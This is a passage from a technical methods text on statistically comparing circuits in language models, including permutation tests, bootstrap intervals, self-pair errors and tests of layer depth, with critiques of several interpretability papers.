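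ANOSIM, the Mantel test and PERMANOVA can all give a significant result because circuits vary more in some categories than in others, even if the typical circuit is the same. Anderson and Walsh compared the three tests in a 2013 simulation study and found ANOSIM and the Mantel test very sensitive to unequal spread. PERMANOVA was largely unaffected when the groups were of equal size. With unequal groups, it rejected too often when the smaller group had more spread and too rarely when the larger group did. The simplest protection is therefore to extract the same number of circuits for every category. A companion test, PERMDISP, checks for unequal spread by comparing how far the circuits lie from the centre of their own category.

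### The probe-prompting study

The probe-prompting study from the first section shows why it matters to state what was shuffled. In the 2026 version of *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo examined how Gemma-2-2B recalls facts in four domains: US state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. To check whether features are stable, they compared attribution graphs for the 97 entities and five wordings mentioned earlier. With 2,000 permutations, p was below 0.001 in every domain.

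| Domain | Pairs | Mean Jaccard index | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

These figures appear to compare different entities within a domain, such as Texas with California, although Birardi and Paulo present them as evidence that an entity keeps the same features when the wording changes. The numbers of pairs match comparisons between entities. Fifty entities make exactly 1,225 pairs, 21 make 210, 14 make 91 and 12 make 66, for a total of 97 entities. Comparing the five wordings of each entity would have given ten pairs per entity, or 970 in total.

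The paper does not specify what the permutations shuffled, and the p-values mean different things depending on the answer.

- If they shuffled entity labels among the graphs, a low p-value would mean that graphs for the same entity resemble one another more than graphs for different entities do. This would support the claim about stability, but it needs a comparison of same-entity and different-entity pairs, which the table doesn't contain.
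- If they shuffled domain labels among the entities, it would mean that entities in the same domain have more similar graphs. That requires the overlap between domains, which the paper does not report.
- If they replaced the features with random ones from the dictionary, almost any real overlap would be significant, because the pool is so large. Two random sets of 500 from its roughly 2.5 million features would share 0.1 features on average.

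Even a significant result from a test of the domain labels would be hard to interpret, because each domain has its own kind of sentence, and this shared template could account for much of the similarity within a domain. Birardi and Paulo compare the graphs for two prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a city and differ only in the city, Dallas or Oakland. The graphs share 148 features, while 55 appear only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland one, which gives an index of 0.56. Of the shared features, 119 also have the same role in both graphs, and these account for about half of each graph's total influence on the answer. Birardi and Paulo describe features of this kind as mostly responding to words such as "is" and prepositions, or to the task itself. Overlap is higher in early layers, which they attribute to structural features reused for every entity, and this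 also fits the template explanation.

Their intervention experiments are better evidence that the features for an entity carry its identity. They suppressed the features they had labelled as belonging to one state, amplified those of another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With the best choice of feature groups and strength for each pair, this worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Random features, matched in number and layer, worked for 0.7%. In a separate test with Dallas as the target, 22 hand-picked and hand-labelled features worked for 38 of 49 source states. When the labels were shuffled among those features, the intervention worked for none of the states. These experiments show that the labels matter for steering the model, but they don't measure whether the graphs for an entity resemble one another across wordings.

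The researcher could answer that question with a blocked test on the graphs. If every state is prompted with the same five wordings, the 50 states give 250 graphs. The researcher would use only pairs of graphs with different wordings and compute the mean similarity of same-state pairs minus that of different-state pairs. To get a p-value, they would shuffle the state labels separately within each wording. A template shared by all states would raise both means equally, so a positive gap would have to come from the states. Testing the domains would require new prompts with a sentence form that works for states, books, products and paintings. Each shuffle would also have to give all of an entity's graphs the same domain label.

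## How uncertain is a measured similarity?

A label-shuffling test gives a p-value for the gap between categories, but no margin of error for the gap or the similarities themselves. A Jaccard index of 0.34 between two tasks' circuits might have been 0.25 or 0.45 with different prompts. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates this uncertainty by treating the original data as the population and drawing new data sets from it.

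### The bootstrap step by step

Suppose a researcher writes ten separate sets of prompts and uses each set to extract one addition circuit and one subtraction circuit. Seven of the ten pairs of circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.40 and three have an index of 0.20, so the mean is 0.34.

1. Choose the resampling unit. Here it is a prompt set, together with the index it produced.
2. Draw ten sets from the ten at random, with replacement. Some sets will come up more than once and others not at all.
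3. Compute the mean index of the sets drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting means. They are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

This example doesn't need simulation, because the number of 0.40s in a resample follows a binomial distribution. A resample contains three or fewer of them 1.1% of the time and four or fewer 4.7% of the time, so the 2.5th percentile is four, which gives a mean of 0.28 as the lower end of the interval. The 97.5th percentile is ten, which gives a mean of 0.40 as the upper end.

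A percentile interval can be off if the bootstrap values are not centred on the estimate, or if the statistic varies more at some values than at others. Both are common for an index that cannot go below 0 or above 1. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval uses the same bootstrap values but takes its ends from different percentiles. Instead of the percentile with normal quantile z, which is −1.96 or 1.96 for a 95% interval, it uses

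Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the proportion of bootstrap values below the estimate, with ties counted as half. The acceleration a measures skewness, and the researcher computes it by leaving out one unit at a time. In the example, z₀ is −0.04 and a is −0.046, so the interval runs from the 1.2nd to the 95.8th percentile, or from 0.28 to 0.38. With only ten units, both intervals tend to be too narrow, and drawing more resamples does not help.

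### What an interval adds to a p-value

A permutation test and a bootstrap both recompute a statistic thousands of times, but on different data. The permutation test shuffles the category labels, so category makes no difference in the shuffled data and the gaps centre near zero. The bootstrap resamples the circuits with their labels attached, so its gaps centre near the observed gap. Their spread estimates how much the gap would vary from one study to the next.

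In the four-against-four example from the previous section, the p-value was 1/35, but the bootstrap interval has zero width. The index never varied within either kind of pair, so every resample of the circuits gives a gap of exactly 0.10, provided that no circuit is compared with itself. The gap is still uncertain. These eight circuits happened to show no variation, and the bootstrap can only reproduce variation that is present in the data.

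An interval for a Jaccard index is best compared with the index expected by chance. Excluding zero means little, because the index cannot be negative and random circuits usually overlap a little. If each circuit contained half of the pool, the chance index would be 0.33, which lies inside the interval of 0.28 to 0.40. One way to account for chance is to subtract the chance index in every resample and report an interval for the difference. For the within-between gap, zero is already the right reference.

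### Choosing the resampling unit

The choice of unit determines which sources of variation the interval covers, and so what the researcher can claim.

| Resampling unit | Work to repeat in each resample | Variation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Circuit discovery and the comparison | Changes in the circuits with other prompts of the same kind |
| Finished circuits | The comparison only | Differences among circuits like those extracted |
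| Categories | The average over categories | Differences between these categories and others of the same kind |

Resampling prompts requires finding a new circuit for each of hundreds of resamples. Methods such as EAP-IG score each edge on every prompt and then average the scores, so if the per-prompt scores are stored, each resample needs only a new average and a new selection of edges. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, must be rerun in full for each resample.

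Rerunning circuit discovery on resampled prompts tends to lower the measured similarity between two tasks, because resampling adds noise to both circuits on top of the noise already in the original prompts. The bootstrap values can therefore centre well below the original estimate. Their mean is worth reporting next to that estimate, because a large difference means the percentile interval is unreliable.

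Units should also be independent, but prompts often are not. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. If a researcher resamples individual prompts from a few templates, the interval applies only to those templates. To support a claim about other wordings, they would have to resample whole templates, each with all its prompts. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is practically unlimited.

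One study may need several resampling units. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) examined features in a model that predicts protein structures. To estimate how strongly a feature favours a certain kind of site, they resampled whole proteins, because positions in the same protein are not independent. They also selected the best feature for each of 35 concepts in each of 21 layers. Across these 735 features, they found a rank correlation of 0.51 between how well a feature recovered its concept and how consistently it reappeared across training seeds.

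Resampling the 35 concepts, each with all its layers, gave an interval of 0.39 to 0.59. Treating the 735 features as independent would have given an interval about half as wide, roughly 0.45 to 0.56.

### Ten circuits are not 45 observations

Ten circuits make 45 pairs, and each circuit appears in nine of them. If one circuit is unusual, all nine of its similarities may be low. Resampling the pairs as if they were independent ignores this dependence, as shuffling pairs did in the previous section.

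The size of the error depends on how much of the variation belongs to whole circuits. Suppose the similarity of two circuits is an overall mean, plus a contribution from each circuit, plus a contribution specific to the pair, and that each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of the mean over all pairs of n circuits is then

4 × 0.05² / n + 2 × 0.05² / (n(n − 1))

For ten circuits, the standard error is 0.032, but resampling the 45 pairs would give about 0.012. If the mean similarity were 0.20, resampling pairs would give an interval from 0.18 to 0.22, when it should run from about 0.14 to 0.26. The problem gets worse with more circuits, and with 40 the interval would be about five times too narrow.

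The same kind of dependence appears in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of language models' research ideas that compares proposals in pairs within 200 groups of four, giving six pairs per group. Resampling whole groups instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals for the four models by 11% to 27%. In that test, each pair is linked only to others in its own group. Ten circuits form a single group in which all 45 pairs are linked, directly or through other circuits, so treating the pairs as independent can understate the uncertainty by much more.

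*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a study of product recommendations, handles this by resampling groups of related prompts. For rewordings that added a constraint, it reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.135, with an interval from 0.098 to 0.175.

The within-between gap is less sensitive to unusual circuits. If all categories have the same number of circuits, a circuit that overlaps more with every other circuit raises the within-category and between-category means equally, leaving the gap unchanged. The effects of clusters of similar circuits do not cancel this way, so resampling whole circuits is still necessary.

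### The self-pair error

Resampling circuits creates a different problem, because the same circuit can come up twice. Its similarity with itself is 1, which has nothing to do with how similar different circuits are. In a resample of ten circuits, any two places hold the same original with probability 1/10, so an average of 4.5 of the 45 pairs are self-pairs. If the real mean is 0.20, the average bootstrap mean becomes

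0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

In general, the error adds (1 − J)/n to a mean similarity of J. It can also create a gap between categories where none exists. Suppose two categories have four circuits each, every pair has an index of 0.20, and the researcher resamples within each category. On average, a quarter of the same-category pairs are then self-pairs, which raises the same-category mean to 0.40. Different-category pairs are unaffected, so the gap is 0.20 instead of zero.

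The solution is to leave out every pair whose two members come from the same original circuit. Other repeated pairs should stay, so if circuit 3 is drawn twice and circuit 5 once, their similarity counts twice. The code should compare the circuits' original labels instead of removing every pair with a similarity index of 1, because two separate extractions can return identical circuits.

A simple check is to compute the fraction of bootstrap values that exceed the original estimate, which should usually be near one half. With self-pairs included, the fraction is often close to one, and the BCa correction is then too extreme to be useful.

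### Averaging similarity across categories

Many studies report one similarity averaged over several categories, such as arithmetic, grammar and factual recall. A nested bootstrap resamples at two levels:

1. Draw as many categories as the study has, with replacement.
2. Within each category drawn, resample its circuits, or resample its prompts and rerun discovery. If a category comes up twice, make a separate draw for each copy.
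3. Compute the mean similarity within each category, without self-pairs, and average these means.
4. Repeat, and take the percentiles of the averages.

To get an interval for the studied categories alone, skip the first step and include each category once.

The two intervals can differ greatly. Suppose six categories have mean similarities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.03. The overall mean is 0.30. With the categories fixed, its standard error is 0.03/√6, or about 0.012, which gives an interval of about 0.28 to 0.32. The nested bootstrap gives roughly 0.21 to 0.39, because six other categories could have quite different similarities. Extracting more circuits per category would narrow the first interval but hardly affect the second.

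If the statistic is the similarity between categories, the self-pair error also occurs at the category level. The statistic should exclude comparisons between two copies of the same category, such as arithmetic, because they don't measure similarity between different categories.

Categories can be treated as fixed when they are the only ones of interest. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from the same word-frequency condition were more similar than circuits from different conditions in all five models, by 0.013 to 0.032. They chose the frequency bands to represent rare to common words, not as a random sample of conditions, so resampling the bands would make little sense. An interval for the gap should instead reflect how much the gap would vary with new prompts from the same bands.

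An interval over fixed categories does not cover categories the study left out, and resampling the categories helps only if the studied ones reasonably represent the omitted ones. Neither kind of interval covers other models or other settings of the discovery method. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects language models, lists the resampling unit for each measure and notes that the intervals do not cover a different sample of models, datasets or prompt families.

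### How much do circuits change when discovery is rerun?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to circuit discovery. Their three tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. For each combination of model and task, they made 100 data sets by resampling the prompts, ran EAP-IG on each, and computed the Jaccard index between every pair of circuits.

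| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The mean over the eight results is 0.561, but it falls to 0.50 without the perfect score for GPT-2 small, which comes from a circuit with only one edge. A mean of 0.50 implies that two circuits for the same task in the same model typically shared about two thirds of their edges if they were the same size.

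Individual pairs varied even more. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation of the index was 0.33, almost as large as its mean of 0.39. In a separate comparison, the same method found a circuit with only seven edges for this task and model, so changing one or two edges could change the index substantially.

Part of the instability comes from differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues used activation patching to measure each edge's exact effect for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With EAP, a faster gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

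Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the cutoff still turns small differences in score into the presence or absence of an edge. Suppose ten edges are always in the circuit and another 20 are so close to the cutoff that each is included half the time. The average circuit has 20 edges. Two such circuits share about 15 edges and contain about 25 between them, so their index is about 0.60, even though half of the average circuit never changes. A circuit can therefore have a reliable core that an index of this size doesn't reveal, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

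They also tested circuits on newly generated data sets and on paraphrased prompts, which gave mean indices of 0.790 and 0.799. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise, but this seems doubtful because the comparisons differ in more than the resampling method. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit's output disagreed with the full model's on 66% of inputs with bootstrap data but only 15% with newly generated data. Resampling the same kind of prompts should not cause such a large difference. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations included in all three comparisons, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new data and 0.80 for paraphrases.

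Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean index of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap data sets, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of their eight results, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold. For comparing tasks, the index between reruns is perhaps a more useful reference than a fixed threshold. For example, an index of 0.38 between addition and subtraction circuits is close to the highest value one could expect if two addition circuits from resampled prompts have an index of 0.42, but it suggests a real difference if the addition circuits have an index of 0.90.

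A better discovery method can raise this reference value. Wu and colleagues drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared EAP-IG with their own method, CEAP. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step, whereas EAP-IG weights every step equally. CEAP's circuits were at least as similar across the subsets as EAP-IG's, and often more similar. Each comparison uses six pairs from only four circuits, so the standard deviation of the six indices is not a standard error for their mean.

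### Keeping edges with a consistent sign

The bootstrap can also help build a circuit. An edge's score is positive if the edge helps the model do the task and negative if it gets in the way. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) recomputed EAP-IG scores on ten resamples of the prompts. Among edges with non-negligible scores, 9.1% changed sign between resamples for indirect object identification in GPT-2, and 6.5% did for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

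They therefore computed a confidence interval for each edge's score and kept the edge only if the whole interval was beyond a set threshold. The interval was

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation across resamples) / √10

This interval is about three times too narrow as a measure of uncertainty about the edge's true score, because it divides the standard deviation across bootstrap resamples by √10, and that standard deviation already estimates the standard error. With enough resamples, the interval's width would shrink towards zero even if the study had only 20 prompts. If the threshold were zero, more than half of the edges with no true effect would pass.

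The filter can still be useful for its purpose, which is to produce better circuits. On the validation data, it improved scores for all six combinations of model and task on a benchmark measure that rewards circuits for recovering as much task performance as possible. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for matching the full model's behaviour, it improved scores for two combinations and worsened them for four, so Nikankin and colleagues used it only for the first measure. Combined with a different way of selecting edges, it beat the baseline in four of six combinations on the test data.

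A researcher who filters edges this way before comparing circuits should repeat the filtering inside every resample. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the choice of edges.

### Consensus circuits

A consensus circuit contains only the edges that appear in most or all of a collection of circuits. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) built one by pruning the same attribution graph in several ways. An edge present in every pruned version belongs to the core, one present in at least half is contingent, and the rest count as noise. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that appeared in at least one version.

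The pruned versions must not be nested, because if each stricter version lies inside the next looser one, the edges common to all of them are just those of the strictest. Parekh avoided nesting by combining strict cutoffs for nodes with loose ones for edges, and vice versa. Across nine such combinations, pairs of pruned versions had an average Jaccard index of about one third.

An edge's frequency here measures its robustness to the pruning settings, not to the choice of prompts, because all the versions come from one graph for one prompt. To measure robustness to prompts, one would build the collection from bootstrap data sets instead. Requiring an edge to appear in every resample is then a bad idea. An edge with a 95% chance of appearing in each resample has a 60% chance of appearing in all of 10 resamples, but only a 0.6% chance of appearing in all of 100. A cutoff such as 90% of resamples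 avoids this problem.

The bootstrap also works poorly for the size of a strict consensus. Parekh resampled 25 pruning settings and reports an interval of 180 to 265 edges. Each resample leaves out some settings, so there are fewer chances to exclude an edge. Every resampled consensus is therefore at least as large as the real one, and the interval cannot extend below the real size. The researcher also chose the 25 settings on a regular grid rather than sampling them at random.

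Comparing the consensus circuits of two tasks reduces the noise from borderline edges, but it may increase the overlap between unrelated tasks, because the most stable edges are often those that many tasks use. When Méloux and colleagues varied the discovery settings for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten most frequently selected edges ran from one MLP block to another or from an MLP block to the output. A control task used as a baseline should therefore go through the same consensus procedure.

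### A noise floor for transfer between task variants

Another way to compare circuits is to test whether the circuit for one version of a task also works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does this for 136 pairs of task variants, such as prompts that use names and prompts that use single letters instead. It measures faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers. If variant B's circuit recovers 90% on B's test prompts and variant A's circuit recovers 80% on the same prompts, the shortfall is ten percentage points.

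Some shortfall could arise by chance because each variant has only 200 test prompts. To estimate how much, the study draws two bootstrap samples of a variant's test prompts and records the absolute difference in the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit between them. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of these differences as the variant's noise floor. Transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6.

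By this rule, 43 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither. The study treats those seven pairs as its strongest evidence that variants of one task can use different mechanisms.

The floor probably overstates the noise from the choice of test prompts. It comes from two independent samples of prompts, whereas the real comparison tests both circuits on the same prompts, which usually makes the difference between them less noisy. But the floor leaves out the uncertainty in the circuits, because the study does not rerun discovery on resampled prompts. For one of the seven pairs, two versions of indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B, the shortfall was 24.2 points in one direction and 6.4 in the other, against a floor of 4.7. The larger shortfall is convincing, but a new set of discovery prompts might well change the smaller one by a few points. An analysis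 that included this uncertainty would resample the 600 discovery prompts for each variant, extract new circuits, and recompute the shortfall on resampled test prompts.

In the same study, circuits from two separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions had indices of 0.30 to 0.48. The choice of prompts could therefore explain much of the difference between those pairs and a perfect match, but probably not all of it.

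## Are two circuits spread over the layers in the same way?

Two circuits that share few elements can still lie at similar depths in a model. Some claims concern only depth, for example that addition circuits lie earlier than grammar circuits. A chi-square test is the standard way to compare how two groups fall into categories, which here are the layers. Models have many layers and circuits are often small, so researchers usually combine neighbouring layers into bands first.

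### The table and the statistic

Suppose a researcher extracts feature circuits from addition prompts and grammar prompts in a 12-layer model and counts the features in each band.

| | Layers 1–4 | Layers 5–8 | Layers 9–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Grammar | 10 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

If the two circuits had the same distribution, the expected count in each cell would be its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. Here that gives 15, 15 and 10 in both rows. The statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

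χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Each row contributes 25/15 + 0 + 25/10, so χ² is 8.33. There are (rows − 1) × (columns − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom, because two cells determine all the others once the totals are fixed. The p-value is 0.016.

Since χ² grows with the number of features, it is a poor effect size. Cramér's V corrects for this:

V = √(χ² / (N × k))

N is the grand total and k is the smaller of (rows − 1) and (columns − 1). V is 0 when the rows have identical proportions and 1 when two circuits have no band in common. Here V is √(8.33/80), or 0.32. V is never negative, so it tends to be above zero even when the null hypothesis is true. Two random samples of 40 from the same three-band distribution would typically give a V of around 0.16.

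A simpler effect size is the share of one circuit's features that would have to change band to match the other circuit. In this table it is 25%, because moving ten addition features from the early band to the late band would make the rows equal.

### Counts that are not independent

The chi-square test treats the 80 features as independent observations, but features from the same prompt often cluster. If the model uses several features for one step of its computation on a prompt, they may all lie in neighbouring layers.

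Suppose each category has eight prompts that contribute five features each. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike features from the same prompt are than features from different prompts. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all the features from each prompt lie in the same band. With m features per prompt and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance of the counts grows by the design effect:

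design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and 40 features carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Dividing χ² by the design effect gives 3.79, which raises the p-value from 0.016 to 0.15. V is still 0.32 because clustering changes the uncertainty, not the observed proportions.

This correction is approximate and needs an estimate of ρ, which is hard to get from a few prompts. Shuffling whole prompts avoids both problems. The researcher keeps each prompt's three counts together, shuffles the category labels among the 16 prompts, adds up the new rows and recomputes χ². There are 6,435 distinct ways to divide the prompts into two groups of eight. In the extreme case where all five features from each prompt lie in one band, this test gives a p-value of 0.60 for the table above, while the ordinary chi-square test still gives 0.016.

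If the two rows come from the same prompts, as when a researcher runs two discovery methods on each prompt, the researcher should instead swap the labels within each prompt. Both versions need several circuits per task, as does the label-shuffling test.

The right unit also depends on the claim. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measures how far attention heads in a language model shift their attention towards a passage, using 24 heads in each of four layers. The largest shift in layer 39 is 4.5 times the median shift in the three control layers, but comparing a maximum with a median inflates the ratio for any layer. After a shuffle of the head labels among all 96 heads, a randomly chosen layer still scored 3.46. The study instead reports the ratio of the two medians, 1.90. It gives no p-value, because a claim about a layer needs layers as its units and the study had only four.

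Elements that belong to both circuits create a different kind of dependence. They add the same counts to both rows, which makes the rows more alike than independent samples would be, so the ordinary test is too conservative. Suppose the addition and grammar circuits share 20 features, eight in the early band, eight in the middle and four in the late. Without these features, the rows are 12, 7, 1 and 2, 7, 11. The differences between the rows are unchanged, but χ² rises to 15.5 and p falls to 0.0004, before any correction for clustering. When the circuits are the same size, leaving out the shared elements tests the same hypothesis, because the full distributions are equal if and only if the unshared elements have equal distributions.

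### Small counts and the choice of bands

The p-value from the chi-square distribution is an approximation that can be inaccurate when expected counts are small. A common rule requires an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. A looser rule for larger tables allows up to a fifth of the cells to have expected counts below 5, if none is below 1. Two ten-head circuits in three bands can't satisfy the stricter rule, because 20 heads in six cells average only 3.3 per cell.

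Fisher's exact test doesn't need the chi-square approximation. It holds the row and column totals fixed, computes the hypergeometric probability of every possible table, and adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. If one circuit has 6, 3 and 1 heads in the three bands and the other has 1, 3 and 6, Fisher's test gives p = 0.027. The chi-square approximation gives 0.028, so breaking the rule barely changes the p-value here.

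For tables too large to enumerate, a Monte Carlo p-value is a good substitute for Fisher's test. The researcher shuffles the circuit labels among the individual elements and calculates the p-value for χ² as in the label-shuffling test. Both methods handle small counts but don't account for clustering, because they treat every element as independent.

Two short lists of heads must be spread very differently over the layers for the difference to be statistically significant. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses heatmaps to compare two ways of scoring retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long prompt. In two large models, both scores favour late layers, but the older one also picks out heads in early and middle layers. If all of the new score's top ten heads were in late layers, at least five of the older score's top ten would have to be in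 earlier layers for Fisher's two-sided exact test to give p < 0.05.

Researchers should fix the bands before looking at the counts, for example as thirds of the model's depth, because the choice of bands affects the p-value. In the addition and grammar table, merging the middle band with the late one gives p = 0.021, while merging it with the early one gives p = 0.010. Twelve layers can be cut into three consecutive bands in 55 ways, so a researcher who picks the cut with the clearest difference can't use the ordinary p-value. If the bands depend on the data, the permutation test should repeat the search for the best cut in every shuffle.

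### When the order of the layers matters

A chi-square test gives the same result if the bands are rearranged. Swapping the early and middle columns turns the rows into 15, 20, 5 and 15, 10, 15, and χ² is still 8.33. But the original table shows a steady shift towards later layers that the rearranged one lacks. A trend test, which scores the bands 1, 2 and 3 and compares the two circuits' mean scores, gives p = 0.004 for the original table and 0.15 for the rearranged one.

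Using a separate column for each layer makes the problem worse. Suppose one circuit has one head in each of layers 1 to 5, and another has one in each of layers 6 to 10. Each column then contains one head, so every shuffle of the heads gives the same χ² and the exact p-value is 1. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the heads by layer and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It gives p = 0.008, because only two of the 252 arrangements separate the groups completely.

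| Method | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | Any difference between bands | Ignores their order |
| Mann–Whitney test | One circuit tending to lie deeper | Can miss a difference in spread |
| Permutation of the median layer | A shift, measured in layers | The median is unstable with few elements |
| Cumulative depth curves | A shift or a difference in spread | Need a permutation test for a p-value |

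If one circuit is split equally between the first and last layers and another is concentrated in the middle, a Mann–Whitney test would detect no difference between them, but a chi-square test would detect a very large one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic detects both this kind of difference and a shift toward earlier or later layers. It is the largest vertical gap between the two circuits' cumulative depth curves, which show what share of each circuit lies at or below each depth. If elements from the same prompt cluster together, the researcher should shuffle whole prompts when testing any of these statistics.

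A heatmap is sometimes enough to show that a circuit is not spread evenly over the layers. *Gaze Heads* (2026) describes attention heads in a vision-language model that attend to the part of an image the model is describing. The model has 1,152 heads in 36 layers, and the 100 strongest gaze heads are concentrated in roughly layers 20 to 28, with virtually none before layer 15. An even spread would put about 40 of them in those early layers, so a formal test against an even spread would add little. Layer-level steering was also effective in the same middle-to-late band, which is independent evidence that the band matters. Two groups of heads are harder to compare by eye, and the published comparisons below use a rank test, a permutation test on medians and cumulative curves instead of a chi-square test.

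### Task-recognition heads

A language model doing in-context learning works out a task from examples in its prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) distinguishes two parts of this ability. Task-recognition heads push the output towards the set of possible labels, while task-learning heads push it towards the correct label and away from the others. The paper compares which layers contain these two types of head with which layers contain induction heads, using six models and seven text-classification datasets.

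| Model | Mean layer, task learning | Mean layer, induction | Mean layer, task recognition | p, learning vs induction | p, induction vs recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 0.85 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.1 | 0.72 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Llama3.2-3B | 14.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 | 0.041 | 1 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.1 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 0.31 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 44.1 | 56.8 | 0.0012 | printed as 0 |
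| Yi-34B | 36.6 | 38.2 | 47.2 | 0.072 | printed as 0 |

The table covers the top 3% of heads of each type, and the p-values come from Mann–Whitney tests. Task-recognition heads were on average 6 to 13 layers deeper than induction heads, and they remained deeper when Yang and colleagues used the top 5% or 10% instead. In some models, whether task-learning heads were deeper than induction heads depended on the cutoff.

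The p-values are too small to come from one list of heads per type. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the top 3% is about 30. Even if all 30 task-recognition heads were deeper than all 30 induction heads, the exact p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Yang and colleagues presumably pooled the lists from the seven datasets, which would give about 210 entries per type. The p-values printed as zero were probably rounded down, because the two p-values near 10⁻⁴⁵ are exactly four and six times the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store.

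Pooling the seven lists counts the same head up to seven times, and Yang and colleagues found that task-recognition and induction heads were largely consistent across datasets. If every head appeared in all seven lists, the design effect would be 7, and the Llama3-8B p-value would rise from 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ to about 10⁻⁷, which is still strong evidence of a difference in depth. The weaker differences between task-learning and induction heads might not remain significant after a similar correction.

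A more serious concern is that each type of head has its own scoring rule. The task-recognition score measures how much of a head's output lies along the label directions, so it grows with the size of the output. The task-learning score divides by that amount, and the induction score uses only attention patterns. If heads in later layers have larger outputs, the scoring rules alone could make task-recognition heads appear deeper.

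Scores that compare a head's output directly with output words may also favour late layers, because an early head's output still passes through many other components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* raises this possibility for its own score and checks it with activation patching, which accounts for the later components. The top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B were again concentrated in the upper layers.

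For their own check, Yang and colleagues tracked how the model scored words through the layers. The correct label scored higher than the wrong labels after only a few layers, but the labels as a group outscored unrelated words much later. This agrees with the order of the heads, but the check also relies on treating intermediate states as final outputs, so it shares some of the same weakness. Activation patching would be a stronger check here too.

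### Heads for two-step questions

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, compared the depths of two groups of heads in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 720 heads. They used questions that require two facts in sequence, such as which company made a video game and which language is associated with that company. The company is the bridge entity, which the model needs to reach the final answer.

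For each head, they restored its clean activation in a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the right word returned. They did this once for the bridge entity and once for the final answer, and averaged the results over 100 cases. Fifty-four heads recovered at least 1% for one of the two targets. Of these, 14 affected the bridge entity more than twice as much as the final answer, nine did the reverse, and 31 fell between.

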